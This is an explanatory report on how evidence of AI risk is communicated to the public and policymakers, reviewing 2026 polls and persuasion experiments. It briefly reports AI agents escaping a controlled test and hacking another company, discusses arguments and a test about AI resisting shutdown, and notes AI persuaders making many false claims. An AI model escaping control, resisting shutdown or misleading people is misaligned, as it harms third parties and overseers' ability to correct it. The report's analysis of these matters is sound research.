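# Communicating evidence of AI risk to the public and to policymakers

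## What counts as evidence of AI risk, who is it for, and what would count as communicating it well?

AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause serious harm through misuse, undetected faults, or systems that act against the wishes of the people who run them. The term covers near-term harms, which are already happening or expected soon, such as job loss, bias and harm to children. It also covers existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's future. Specialists disagree about how large these risks are, especially existential risk.

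In 2026 that disagreement entered everyday politics in the United States. In September a researcher quit Anthropic, a leading AI company, and accused it of gambling with people's lives (Landymore, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the top American AI firms to slow down together. President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, a Pulse of NH report on an October poll. Voters who hear both sides have almost no way to check the claims of either.

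Writing on how to communicate AI risk began with people who thought the public misunderstood it. In 2018 Seth Baum published a paper on false claims about superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans. His summary, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation*, starts from the finding that false information lingers in memory even after people accept a correction, so he gave preventing false claims priority over rebutting them. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) catalogued objections to concern about AI risk, from "too far off" to "we can always turn it off", and likened their spread to climate denial. The scientific consensus Yampolskiy described was agreement within the AI safety community, which people tend to join because they are already worried. He set aside most other AI researchers as the wrong experts. In May 2023 the Center for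 AI Safety, an American nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers signed it, along with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Researchers have since begun to test in experiments whether such warnings change minds and whether talk of extinction draws attention away from near-term harms.

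### Five kinds of evidence

Recorded incidents are the easiest kind of evidence to grasp. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, OpenAI revealed in the summer of 2026 that its AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps without a person directing each one) had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems without either company knowing at first.

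A model evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or tends to do, usually run before or soon after release. A tester might build a copy of a company's network, instruct the model to reach a protected file, and count how often it succeeds. The result describes the model's behaviour in that setting. The danger outside that setting depends on who gets access to the model, what safeguards are running and how well real networks are defended.

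A measured trend combines many such results over time. In March 2025 METR, a research group that tests AI systems, ranked software tasks by how long they take a skilled person and looked for the task length at which models succeed half the time. That length had doubled about every seven months for six years. Extending such a trend past the last measurement is a forecast.

Expert judgment covers individual estimates, surveys of specialists and formal forecasts. The Straits Times reported that Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within the next decade at more than 10 percent. One person's estimate carries limited weight, less than a survey of many experts, and nobody can yet check any of these predictions against the outcome.

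The last kind of evidence is theoretical argument. One well-known argument is that a capable enough system may resist shutdown even if no one gave it that aim, because it will do better at almost any goal if nobody switches it off. Yampolskiy lists the standard reply, which is that drives toward self-preservation do not appear on their own and somebody would have to program them in.

Settled evidence concerns a harm that people have already observed and measured, and on which most experts agree. Of the five kinds of evidence, only recorded incidents can be settled. The other four are predictive, meaning they bear on a harm that has not yet happened. An incident can also be used as predictive evidence. The OpenAI break-in is on record as a computer intrusion, but a speaker who cites it to show that stronger systems will one day permanently escape control is making a prediction. Even Yampolskiy,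 who harshly criticizes people who deny any risk from existing systems, grants that the evidence about superintelligent ones is weaker, since nobody can test a system that does not exist.

People who doubt AI risk use the same kinds of evidence. A failed evaluation, a flattening trend, or a record of few incidents counts in their favor. They also make theoretical arguments. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Michael Shermer, the founder of the Skeptics Society, objected that doomsday scenarios need a long sequence of if-then steps and fail if any step fails. This is a good objection to one detailed scenario, but it is weaker if many separate routes lead to the same harm. Much of the dispute between the two sides is about whether they do.

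### Who has to judge it

Members of the public can check claims against their own experience. They know whether a chatbot has given them false answers and whether their employer has cut jobs. They can also work through a theoretical argument for themselves, which makes it the most accessible to them of the five kinds of evidence. They cannot rerun an evaluation, so they rely on whether they trust the person reporting it. AI companies do much of that reporting, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026) found that 74 percent of American adults had little or no trust in the leaders of those companies. Members of the public can respond by voting, complaining, changing what they buy, or turning up to oppose a data center.

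Legislators and their staff cannot rerun the test either, but they can call the people who ran it to a hearing, have a second expert testify alongside them, and ask for documents. They can then write a law, block one, or fund an agency to investigate further. They mainly lack time, because the same few staff members cover many subjects.

Officials in government agencies are the best placed to check evidence of AI risk. Britain and the United States both have bodies that test advanced models themselves, largely by agreement with the companies. Officials can set standards, enforce rules and decide what the government buys, but only within the powers that legislators have given them. To judge an evaluation, an official needs a table of success rates, with the number of attempts and the safeguards in force. A voter may find it more useful to learn who ran the test and whether the company had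 a say in the write-up.

### Belief, concern, support and action

A speaker may want any of four things from these audiences. Accurate belief means that people's views about a risk, and their confidence in those views, fit the evidence. Concern is how much the risk worries them. Policy support is agreement with a measure such as compulsory safety testing, and action is what people do about the risk.

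Polls on human extinction show how far apart belief in the risk from AI and concern about it can be. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reported that 27 percent of registered voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. In an October poll covered by The Pulse of NH, one-third of adults saw a "high risk" of extinction. Landymore reported that about two-thirds of respondents to a Politico poll saw at least a "moderate" chance of AI destroying humanity. Concern was higher still in a Quinnipiac University poll, where 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

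Policy support is a separate measure. In the same Quinnipiac survey, 86 percent wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slows development, but only 30 percent wanted the companies to stop building powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. Another 47 percent wanted them to slow down. In Jain's poll, just 6 percent of voters named AI as one of their two top issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI. His headline says that they "don't care", which overstates the result. A voter may care about a risk and still rank the cost of living above it, especially if she doubts that her vote will change anything.

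Writers can easily confuse the four. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, a careful comparison of surveys, interprets the 73 percent as showing that most Americans believe there is a risk to human survival. But respondents were asked how concerned they were, and someone can be somewhat concerned about an event she thinks very improbable. Landymore's headline contains the opposite mistake, calling the public "terrified" on the basis of a poll about likelihood.

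A message can raise concern and make people's beliefs less accurate at the same time. A speaker who says of the OpenAI incident only that AI agents broke loose and hacked a company will probably alarm people more than one who adds that the agents were in a controlled test when it began. But some listeners will wrongly believe that a product in ordinary use did this. Similarly, if the best available estimate of some harm is 10 percent and a vivid story moves a listener's estimate from 30 percent to 50, the story would look like a success in a study that measured only concern, even though it made the listener's estimate less accurate. If the listener had instead moved from 1 percent to 8, the story would have increased both concern and accuracy.

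Nobody has a true figure to check predictive evidence against, so accuracy can only mean knowing what a test did, what experts estimate and how widely they differ. In a summary for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, Baum points out that false beliefs about superintelligence could lead people to build a disastrous one, and could also stop them from building one that would have averted some other catastrophe.

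### American opinion in late 2026

In November 2026 Roser, who founded the research publication Our World in Data, compared five recent American surveys. He included only surveys with random samples, not polls of volunteers, which can be badly wrong. One volunteer poll found that 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but when the Pew Research Center asked a randomly recruited panel the same question, the figure was 3 percent.

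Three of the five polls offer a middle answer. They are the Pew survey that McClain and Park reported in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), the poll behind Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), and Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Quinnipiac University Poll's earlier release from March, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and the October poll by Ipsos for ABC News and the Washington Post report no middle answer.

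| Survey, 2026 | Adults | Choice offered | Negative | Middle | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McClain and Park, for Pew, June | 3,488 | More concerned or more excited about AI in daily life | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| Gallup, May | 3,270 | More harm or more good | 39% | 52% | 9% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | 1,320 | Negative or positive impact on the US over ten years | 39% | 35% | 18% |
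| Quinnipiac University Poll, March | 1,397 | More harm or more good in day-to-day life | 55% | none | 34% |
| Ipsos, October, in The Pulse of NH | 2,545 | Bad or good for society | 57% | none | 42% |

Every survey has more negative answers than positive ones, and Roser rightly makes that his main finding, but the size of the gap varies. A speaker could truthfully tell an audience that critics outnumber enthusiasts by more than five to one, citing Pew, or by about four to three, citing Ipsos. The positive share was 9 to 18 percent in surveys that offered a middle answer and 34 to 42 percent in those that didn't. The negative share differed less, so the middle answer seems to draw mostly on people who would otherwise lean favourable. This comparison is rough, because the questions differ in other ways too. Many people do have both positive and negative feelings, however. When Quinnipiac University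 Poll asked about excitement and concern separately in March, 35 percent were excited and 80 percent concerned, so at least 15 percent were both.

Two Ipsos polls also produced very different results. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll reported by The Straits Times, only 11 percent said AI was having a positive impact on society, 39 percent said negative, and the rest were unsure or did not answer. Three weeks later, in the ABC and Post poll, which Ipsos also conducted, 42 percent called AI good for society. Opinion did not swing that far in three weeks, so most of the difference came from the answer choices and perhaps the samples.

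Question wording also affects the trend. Pew's negative share is 52 percent, the same as in 2023. Gallup recorded 40 percent in 2023, 31 in 2025 and 39 in 2026. Quinnipiac's figure rose from 44 percent in April 2025 to 55 the following March and was 53 in September. Whether Americans became more negative about AI in the past year therefore depends on which questions are used. A stable total can also hide changes within age groups. In the Pew data, concern among adults under 30 rose from 39 percent in 2024 to 55 percent, while among people aged 50 to 64 it fell from 56 to 47.

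The harms people have in mind also vary. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about thirteen areas across its two 2026 surveys. People who expected good outnumbered those who expected harm by 41 points for medical research, but those who expected harm led by 63 points for privacy and data security. In Chapman University's yearly survey of fears, AI harming the political process ranked third and AI hurting the economy ranked seventh, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most*. In September, 52 percent told Quinnipiac University Poll that they worried more about people using AI to do harm, while 33 percent worried more about AI agents acting on their own. Views also differ by party, though less than on many subjects. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans think AI is developing too fast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans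 say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

### How researchers test a message

Polls like these measure current opinion. To learn whether a message changed it, researchers mostly use survey experiments, in which they randomly assign people to read different texts, or something unrelated, and then compare their answers. Random assignment makes the groups similar in other respects, so a difference too large to be explained by chance can be attributed to the text. Many of these experiments recruit volunteers online, the sort of sample that Roser excluded. The comparison between groups is still fair because assignment is random, but the level of concern among the volunteers doesn't show how concerned the country is.

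The effect size is how large the difference is. Researchers give it in points on the scale, or divide it by the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's answers spread:

d = (average of those who read the message − average of the comparison group) / standard deviation

If concern on a scale from 0 to 100 averages 55 among people who read a message and 50 in a comparison group, with a standard deviation of 25, the effect size (Cohen's d) is 0.2, which researchers usually call small. A randomly chosen reader would be more concerned than a randomly chosen person from the comparison group about 56 times in 100, compared with 50 if the message had no effect. With thousands of participants, researchers can detect an effect of that size with great confidence, and headlines tend to report that confidence rather than the size of the effect.

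Before-and-after surveys ask people the same questions twice. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,241 people in early 2026 and again that summer. Between the two full samples, opposition to new data centers in people's own area rose by 11.8 points, with an uncertainty range of 6.9 to 16.6. Among those who answered both times, it rose by 12.5 points, with a range of 9.0 to 16.1. The second range is narrower because comparing people with themselves removes lasting differences between individuals. The same people's expectations of AI's overall impact did not detectably change. The design cannot show what caused the shift, since everyone lived through the same four months of news. For the same reason, a study that surveys people before and after they read a message needs a comparison group.

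In a forced-choice message test, people see two or more messages side by side and pick the one they find most convincing. Campaigns like the method because it is cheap and ranks many messages quickly. It measures people's opinions of the messages, so a slogan can win without changing anyone's mind if the readers already agreed with it.

All three methods are open to demand effects, in which people change their answers to fit what they guess the researcher wants, without changing their beliefs. Somebody who answers a question about AI, reads an alarming article and sees the same question five minutes later can easily guess the purpose. Demand effects may be a smaller problem than they seem. In experiments published in 2019, the political scientists Jonathan Mummolo and Erik Peterson told some participants what the researchers hoped to find, and even paid some of them to go along, but this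 did not consistently change the answers. But those experiments were not about AI, and people who are asked the same question twice get stronger hints about the purpose than people who are asked once.

Field experiments avoid most of this because participants do not know they are in a study. A researcher might send each legislator's office one of two versions of a letter, chosen at random, and count the replies, or run an advertisement in some towns and not in others. Either way, the researcher measures what people do. But a reply to a letter shows that an office paid attention; it doesn't show whether anyone there now understands the evidence better.

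## Does hearing the case for AI risk change people's minds, and does the change last?

In 2016 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist with a widely read blog, asked his readers to read an essay and then say how concerned they were about AI risk, and about three thousand did. The last digit of each reader's birth date determined which of five essays they got, according to Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*. Four essays argued that AI is dangerous. The fifth, by the physicist Sean Carroll, was about whether we live in a simulation, and its readers served as the comparison group. Alexander removed the authors' names, and only about a tenth of readers were pretty sure who had written their essay.

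The four AI essays took different approaches. The one from Wait But Why, a popular explainer blog, was a long narrative about the road to superintelligence. Alexander's own essay was a list of frequently asked questions with answers. Lyle Cantor's essay, about a fifth as long as the others, had an academic tone. Cantor stated a claim, answered the most common objection to it, and moved on to the next claim. Michael Cohen argued directly that AI could drive humanity extinct.

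Average concern rose by about 0.5 points on a scale from 1 to 10. Readers of the AI essays were significantly more concerned afterward than readers of Carroll's, but the four AI essays did not differ significantly from one another. With about 700 readers per essay, the study would probably have detected a large advantage for one format but could easily have missed a small one. Beliefs about particular steps in the argument changed by similarly small amounts. For example, the average rating of how likely a superintelligent AI is to turn hostile rose from 6.4 to 6.8, and the rating of how likely human-level AI is to arrive before 2100 rose from 5.7 to 5.9.

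When Alexander asked again a month later, average concern had fallen by about 0.2 points. He estimated that about two-thirds of the effect remained, and readers of each AI essay were still significantly more concerned than the comparison group.

The sample was unusual in that about 60 percent of the readers already knew the AI risk debate fairly well, and only 2 percent had never heard of it. The effect might be smaller than in the general public because these readers had little left to learn, or larger because they trusted an essay more when Alexander had picked it. Scores among readers with only a little familiarity rose by 0.8 points, but Alexander gave little weight to the difference because that group was smaller.

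Dropout makes the one-month result less reliable. A commenter pointed out that 3,627 people filled in the first survey but only 2,347 filled in the second. If readers annoyed by an AI essay were less likely to come back, the effect would look longer-lasting than it was. The comparison group does not fully correct for this, because nobody in it read an AI essay and so nobody could have dropped out for that reason.

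Another commenter raised demand effects. Readers could usually tell whether their essay argued for AI risk, and some may have given a higher number out of politeness to a writer they liked. Alexander had asked only half the sample to rate their concern beforehand. The other half had no earlier number to raise, yet the two halves changed in the same way, so people were probably not just raising an answer they remembered. Politeness is still possible, but it is a less convincing explanation for answers people gave a month later.

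### Before-and-after studies

Later researchers mostly used paid survey-takers, who are closer to the general public than the readers of one blog. In a 2023 study for the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to make extinction risks better known, Alexia Georgiadis recruited 500 American and Dutch adults through Prolific, an online panel, for ten surveys of 50 people each. Participants read a news article or watched a video about AI and extinction. Their average estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction in the next century rose from 13.5 percent beforehand to 20.3 percent afterward.

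Georgiadis also asked people to rank the events most likely to cause extinction. After reading an article or watching a video, an average of 40 percent added AI to their list or moved it up. The figure ranged from 26 to 64 percent depending on the article or video.

The study's main weakness is that it had no comparison group, so it is unclear how much of the 6.8-point rise is new belief and how much is a demand effect, where participants give the answers they think the researchers want. The ranking question has a further problem, because people who simply hadn't thought of AI the first time would add it after any reminder. Georgiadis did not measure how long the change lasted.

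In April 2023 the Observatory ran the same kind of study on 350 Americans and seven more media items. Existential Risk Observatory's *AI x risk in the news* reports that concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10, depending on the item. The average estimate of extinction risk rose by 4 to 11 points, with the largest rise for a *Time* article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who argues that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. The Observatory suggests that trusted outlets have more effect, since items from The Economist and CNN raised concern more than items from Fox News. This is only a guess, because there were just 50 people per item and the items also differed in speaker, length and content. The Fox News video also raised extinction estimates about as much as the Economist item did.

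*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, a 2024 poll by AI Impacts, asked Americans for the probability that advanced AI would lead to extinction or something close to it, before and after they read a short argument for AI risk. A comparison text opened like the others, by announcing an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but then argued only that AI might contribute a lot to music production.

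In the main round of 500 people, 20 percent raised their estimate, 15 percent lowered it and 65 percent kept it the same. Excluding the dud argument, the average rose by about 1.3 points. Two of the real arguments did worse than the dud at raising estimates, and readers rated the dud the third most compelling of the eleven. This was a casual poll with roughly 45 people per argument, too few to show that real arguments do nothing. It does show that many people will give a different number a few minutes later without having learned anything relevant. People who used a slider changed their answers more in both directions than people who typed a number or pressed a button, probably because it is hard to hit the same spot twice.

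Georgiadis's study counted any rise in a person's estimate as an effect and any fall as no effect. Scoring the AI Impacts poll that way would have shown that arguments raised awareness in a fifth of readers, and would have left out the 15 percent whose estimates fell. The average changes are safer to use because random rises and falls tend to cancel out.

### The Harvard book talk

An hour with a speaker might change people's minds more than a short text does. In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes. He then spent 35 minutes answering questions and counterarguments from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, before taking questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what the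 audience thought before and after.

About 180 people came, and 89 completed both surveys. They chose among seven ranges for the probability that AI will cause extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, assuming that AI companies go largely unimpeded. The average, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. A third chose a higher range the second time, 7 percent chose a lower one, and the rest stayed in the same range. Agreement that the risk should be a global priority had almost no room to rise from its starting level of 93 percent, and it reached 96 percent. Strong agreement rose from 73 to 85 percent.

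People who knew less about the subject moved more:

| Familiarity before the talk | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The fall among self-described experts comes from two people, so it means little. The pattern across the other three groups is clearer, and it would make sense if newcomers were hearing most of the arguments for the first time. But the organizers asked about familiarity only after the event, and people who had just spent an hour learning how much there is to know may have underestimated how much they knew beforehand.

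The survey had no comparison group and no follow-up, and the audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book with that title. Kestin and Soares acknowledge these limitations and that people may have felt social pressure to report higher estimates. They calculate that the data are 3,734 times more likely if people tended to raise their estimates than if they were equally likely to raise or lower them. This effectively rules out chance but is not evidence against social pressure, which would also raise the reported estimates.

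They also treat rising confidence as evidence that people updated their beliefs, since those who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident. This evidence is weak, because a fluent speaker could make people both more worried and more certain whether or not the arguments were good. It is also unclear whether the audience ended up better informed. A 2023 survey put a similar question to AI researchers, without assuming that companies go unimpeded, and the median answer was 5 percent and the average 16 percent. The audience's estimates started far above those figures and then rose further. The audience survey did not test whether people knew how much lower most of those researchers' estimates were.

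### Asking people whether they have changed

All these studies either asked people the same question twice or asked it of separate groups. Asking people directly whether a message changed their view is simpler and produces much larger apparent effects. *Effective AI Outreach* (Wilson, 2025) reports on a pilot in which 100 Americans each read one of four short texts about catastrophic AI risk. They spent an average of three minutes in total, and afterwards 79 percent said they were more concerned and 81 percent said they were more supportive of federal regulation. Wilson concluded that public perceptions of AI risk are "highly tractable", meaning easy to shift.

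Participants reported whether the reading had affected their concern by choosing "less concerned", "no change", or "slightly", "moderately" or "much" more concerned. Three of the five answers counted as a success, so someone who clicked at random would have been recorded as more concerned 60 percent of the time. Wilson scored the answers from −1 to +3, so random clicking would also have produced an average shift of +1, compared with the +1.5 he found. Twenty of the participants were his friends and family, who presumably knew what result he was hoping for.

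Wilson's pilot does not show that three minutes of reading made four in five people more worried, because it relied on people's own reports of how their concern had changed. Better answer options and a sample of strangers would not fix this. People are not good at remembering what they thought five minutes ago, and "slightly more concerned" is an easy, polite way to say that a text was worth reading. Without a measurement beforehand or a comparison group, nobody can check the answers. The AI Impacts poll asked people for a number both before and after reading, and 20 percent gave a higher number the second time. The texts and samples differed, so the gap between that 20 percent and the pilot's 79 percent is not a clean measure of the bias, but it is far too large to ignore.

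Of the four texts, a story about humans gradually losing control scored highest, but with 25 readers per text, the differences could be due to chance.

### What comparison groups show

Larger experiments with random assignment do find effects. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments in which a total of 10,800 people were shown headlines about AI. According to Neuroscience News, the headlines about catastrophe raised concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about near-term harms. Because reading a headline is such brief exposure, this is fairly good evidence that reading about AI risk can affect people's views at all.

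Messages in favor of AI can also change people's minds. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (2021), an experiment in a nationally representative American survey, compared people who read a short text presenting AI as social progress with people who read one presenting it as a Pandora's box. The first group was more supportive of AI. Adding pictures, including menacing robots from films, made no difference. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (2025), Brodeur, Cook and Valenta gave 2,142 Americans either a positive or a negative message about AI's effect on the environment. The positive message made people more optimistic about that effect, less supportive of regulating AI and more willing to subsidize it.

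A speaker who persuades an audience should expect someone else to win part of it back within days. None of the studies of the case for AI risk tested this. Their participants heard one side, sometimes with some challenge from a moderator, and gave their answers before anyone else could reply.

One experiment, by Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv, did check whether changes in opinion lasted. It followed more than 1,500 American workers, some of whom took their orders from an algorithm instead of a human manager. According to King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026), working under an algorithm did not change the workers' views on whether governments should use AI in areas such as policing and welfare. Reading expert commentary did change their views, and the change was still present days later. Workers who had been skeptical became more supportive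 after reading about greater accuracy and consistency, while reading about racial bias reduced support.

A delay of several days makes it less likely that the workers were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. But they were judging the use of AI in public offices, which is a much more familiar topic than whether AI could end humanity.

### How long the change lasts

Alexander's one-month survey is the only follow-up among the studies that tested the case for AI risk itself. The best evidence on whether changes last longer than a month comes from studies of other topics. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), thousands of people discussed a British policy question in writing with either an AI system or a human who was trying to persuade them. The human persuaders included champion debaters and professional canvassers.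 A comparison group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and people rated their agreement with the policy from 0 to 100 before and after.

Five to ten months later, 2,782 of the participants rated the same policies again. Among these people, the AI systems had originally moved opinion by 12.9 points more than the comparison chat, and 1.9 points of that effect remained, or about 14 percent. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is about 5 percent of the original effect and too small to distinguish from zero.

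Hackenburg and colleagues argue that an effect lasting months is hard to explain as people telling researchers what they want to hear. That seems right for the 1.9 points that lasted, but it is less reassuring about the 11 that faded. People may have believed the argument and then forgotten it, heard someone else answer it, or never quite believed it.

They also ran a separate experiment in which participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or a professional fundraiser. Compared with a non-political chat, the fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI raised it by about 21 pence. When participants got another chance to donate about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable. The AI risk studies in this section measured only answers to questions, so they don't show whether readers who become more worried act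 on it.

The AI systems were persuasive because they made many checkable claims. Persuaders who made more of these claims in a conversation changed more minds, whether or not the claims were accurate. People's sense that their partner had made things up had almost no relation to how many of the partner's claims were false. A chatbot used to communicate AI risk could therefore make a strong impression and leave people with several new false beliefs.

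### What a communicator can expect

Audiences have changed since most of these studies. Since December 2022 the Existential Risk Observatory has asked Americans to list three events that could cause human extinction within a century, in a question that doesn't mention AI. The share who named AI rose from 7 percent in the first survey to 15 percent by April 2024, 24 percent by December 2025 and 34 percent in a later survey in 2026. The Observatory warns that the method is rough and that the 34 percent doesn't mean much by itself, but the rise is large. A speaker in late 2026 will meet fewer people who have never connected AI with extinction, and if the Harvard pattern holds, people who already know the arguments will change their views less.

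The rise is also bigger than a single message could plausibly produce. The Observatory tentatively attributes the latest increase to faster AI progress and a summer of news about AI systems escaping control.

Converting the immediate effects of a single article, video or talk to a scale from 0 to 100 makes them easier to compare. Alexander's half point on a scale from 1 to 10 becomes about 6 points. Extinction estimates rose by about 7 points in Georgiadis's study and 6 at Harvard, but by only 1 in the AI Impacts poll. Concern rose by 7 to 15 points in the Observatory's second study. The comparison is crude because concern and estimated likelihood are different things, but the larger figures come from a blogger's own readers, an audience that chose to attend a talk, and studies with no comparison group. For an ordinary audience, an increase of somewhere between 1 and 6 points is a more sensible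 expectation. Most people will not change their views at all. At Harvard, 61 percent stayed in the same range, and in the AI Impacts poll, 65 percent gave the same answer twice.

Much of the gain then fades. If opinions on AI risk follow the same pattern as opinions on the British policy questions, an average gain of 5 points might shrink to about 3 after a month and less than 1 by the following year. Hearing the case again might slow the loss, but none of these studies tested repetition.

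## Should a presentation lead with the evidence or with answers to objections?

An evidence-first presentation, as a news article about a worrying test result usually is, opens with findings and their implications and addresses objections later or not at all. A rebuttal-based presentation, such as a web page of "myths about AI", states common objections or false claims one at a time and answers each.

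Leading with the evidence gives listeners facts to reason from. A listener learns that an AI system broke into a test network and why that matters, and she adjusts her view of what such systems can do. She can later apply the same fact to questions the speaker never raised. The approach fails if she already has a reason to discount the evidence. If she thinks AI companies exaggerate what their products can do in order to attract investors, she can dismiss every test result on that ground, and the speaker may never find out why.

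A rebuttal-based presentation starts with the listener's reason for thinking that AI is safe. The speaker states it, explains what is wrong with it and says what is true instead, which should leave the listener free to weigh the evidence. But some listeners will first learn of the objection from the speaker. Others will hold a better version of it than the one the speaker answers, or will resent being told that they believe something foolish. Even a successful rebuttal only removes a reason for thinking that AI is safe, so the speaker still has to give people a reason for thinking it is dangerous.

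### Persuading people with facts

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of fact-heavy persuasion, and it was about British politics. In it, 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The model argued for an assigned position using one of eight strategies, which included telling stories, appealing to the person's moral values, asking about the person's views at length before arguing, and supplying as many facts as possible. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

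Models that supplied facts were the most persuasive. They moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Models that appealed to moral values or listened at length did worse than those given only that instruction. Strategies that produced more checkable claims also tended to persuade more, with each extra claim adding about 0.3 points.

Instructions to use facts also made the claims less accurate. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use facts and fewer than 10 otherwise, but the share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 percent. A typical fact-heavy conversation therefore contained about 15 true claims and 10 false ones, compared with at most 8 true and 2 false with the other strategies.

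The false claims don't seem to have made the conversations more persuasive. Conversations with more false claims were no more persuasive once Hackenburg and colleagues accounted for the total number of claims. They also told one model to make information up, and it became no more persuasive. This test was weak, because the instruction raised the share of false claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Still, both results suggest that a communicator can check every claim and drop the false ones without losing much persuasiveness.

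A human speaker will find it hard to copy the method. In the later study that compared AI systems with debaters and fundraisers, Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to human length and speed. Its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and its advantage over elite debaters who had trained against it disappeared. Most human persuaders said they had relied more on stories, shared values or careful listening than on facts, and they did no better than those who relied on facts.

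More facts may also fail to produce more action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that telling an AI to use information had almost three times as much effect on support for a petition as other instructions did, but did not make people any more likely to sign it.

These experiments support filling a presentation with evidence, but they don't show that a speaker can ignore objections, because the AI could answer each person's objections in conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues found that reading a persuasive 200-word message written by AI models moved opinion by about 7 points, and conversations with the same models moved it 41 to 52 percent further. Some of the extra effect may have come from answering objections, although people also spent longer on the conversations.

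### Facts aimed at a person's own reasons

Experiments with conspiracy believers come closer to testing what makes a rebuttal effective. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand showed that talking with an AI could substantially reduce belief in a conspiracy theory, and the change lasted at least two months. In *Just the Facts* (2026), they tried to find out why. They asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they found convincing, give their evidence for it, and rate their belief from 0 to 100. An AI then argued against the theory over several messages, and the participants rated their belief again. In the first experiment, with 1,290 people, the researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time.

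| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|
| Standard version | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI told to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Exchange presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| AI told to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the version without facts differed reliably from the standard one. In that version, the AI still said the theory was false but relied on analogies, stories and appeals to empathy. The AI told to inform put much less effort into building rapport and did just as well. The experiment could easily have missed differences smaller than about 6 points, so it doesn't show that warmth or appearing neutral has no effect.

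A second experiment tested whether a conversation was needed. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the full conversation, by 11.8 after a single message written for that participant, and by 1.4 after an unrelated chat. Costello and colleagues estimate that the single message had 79 percent of the conversation's effect, with an uncertainty range of 58 to 101 percent. A letter or an email can therefore have most of the effect of a conversation if the writer knows what the reader believes and why.

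The facts in these conversations were mostly rebuttals, in which the AI answered each person's evidence with contrary evidence or another explanation. A person who thought the moon landing was fake because the flag stayed up might learn that a horizontal rod held up its top edge. The result therefore supports rebuttal as long as it contains evidence and addresses a reason the person holds. A speaker facing a hundred people has to guess at their reasons, and rebutting the wrong ones loses much of the advantage.

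Communicators of AI risk should expect weaker results than these, because the conspiracy theories were mostly false and the AI could draw on decades of settled evidence against them. For many questions about future AI, no such evidence exists on either side. The average participant also still believed the theory after the standard conversation in the first experiment, with a rating of about 70. Only 16.5 percent of those who had leaned toward believing the theory ended up leaning against it.

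### Raising objections in front of a general audience

A speaker who can't ask people for their reasons can still raise a likely objection. A message that does this is called two-sided, whether or not it refutes the objection. In 1999 the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe combined 107 comparisons between two-sided and one-sided messages. Two-sided messages that refuted the objection were slightly more persuasive than one-sided ones, with an average correlation of about 0.08 (a Cohen's d of roughly 0.16). Those that left it unanswered were slightly less persuasive, at about −0.05 (a d of roughly −0.10).

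A speaker who wants to inform her audience as well as persuade it should mention serious objections even when she has no good answer to them, and accept that she will be slightly less persuasive than if she raised only the objections she could answer. Suppose she cites a test in which an AI system resisted shutdown. If critics say the instructions invited that behavior and she can't show otherwise, leaving out the criticism would make her audience more confident than the evidence justifies.

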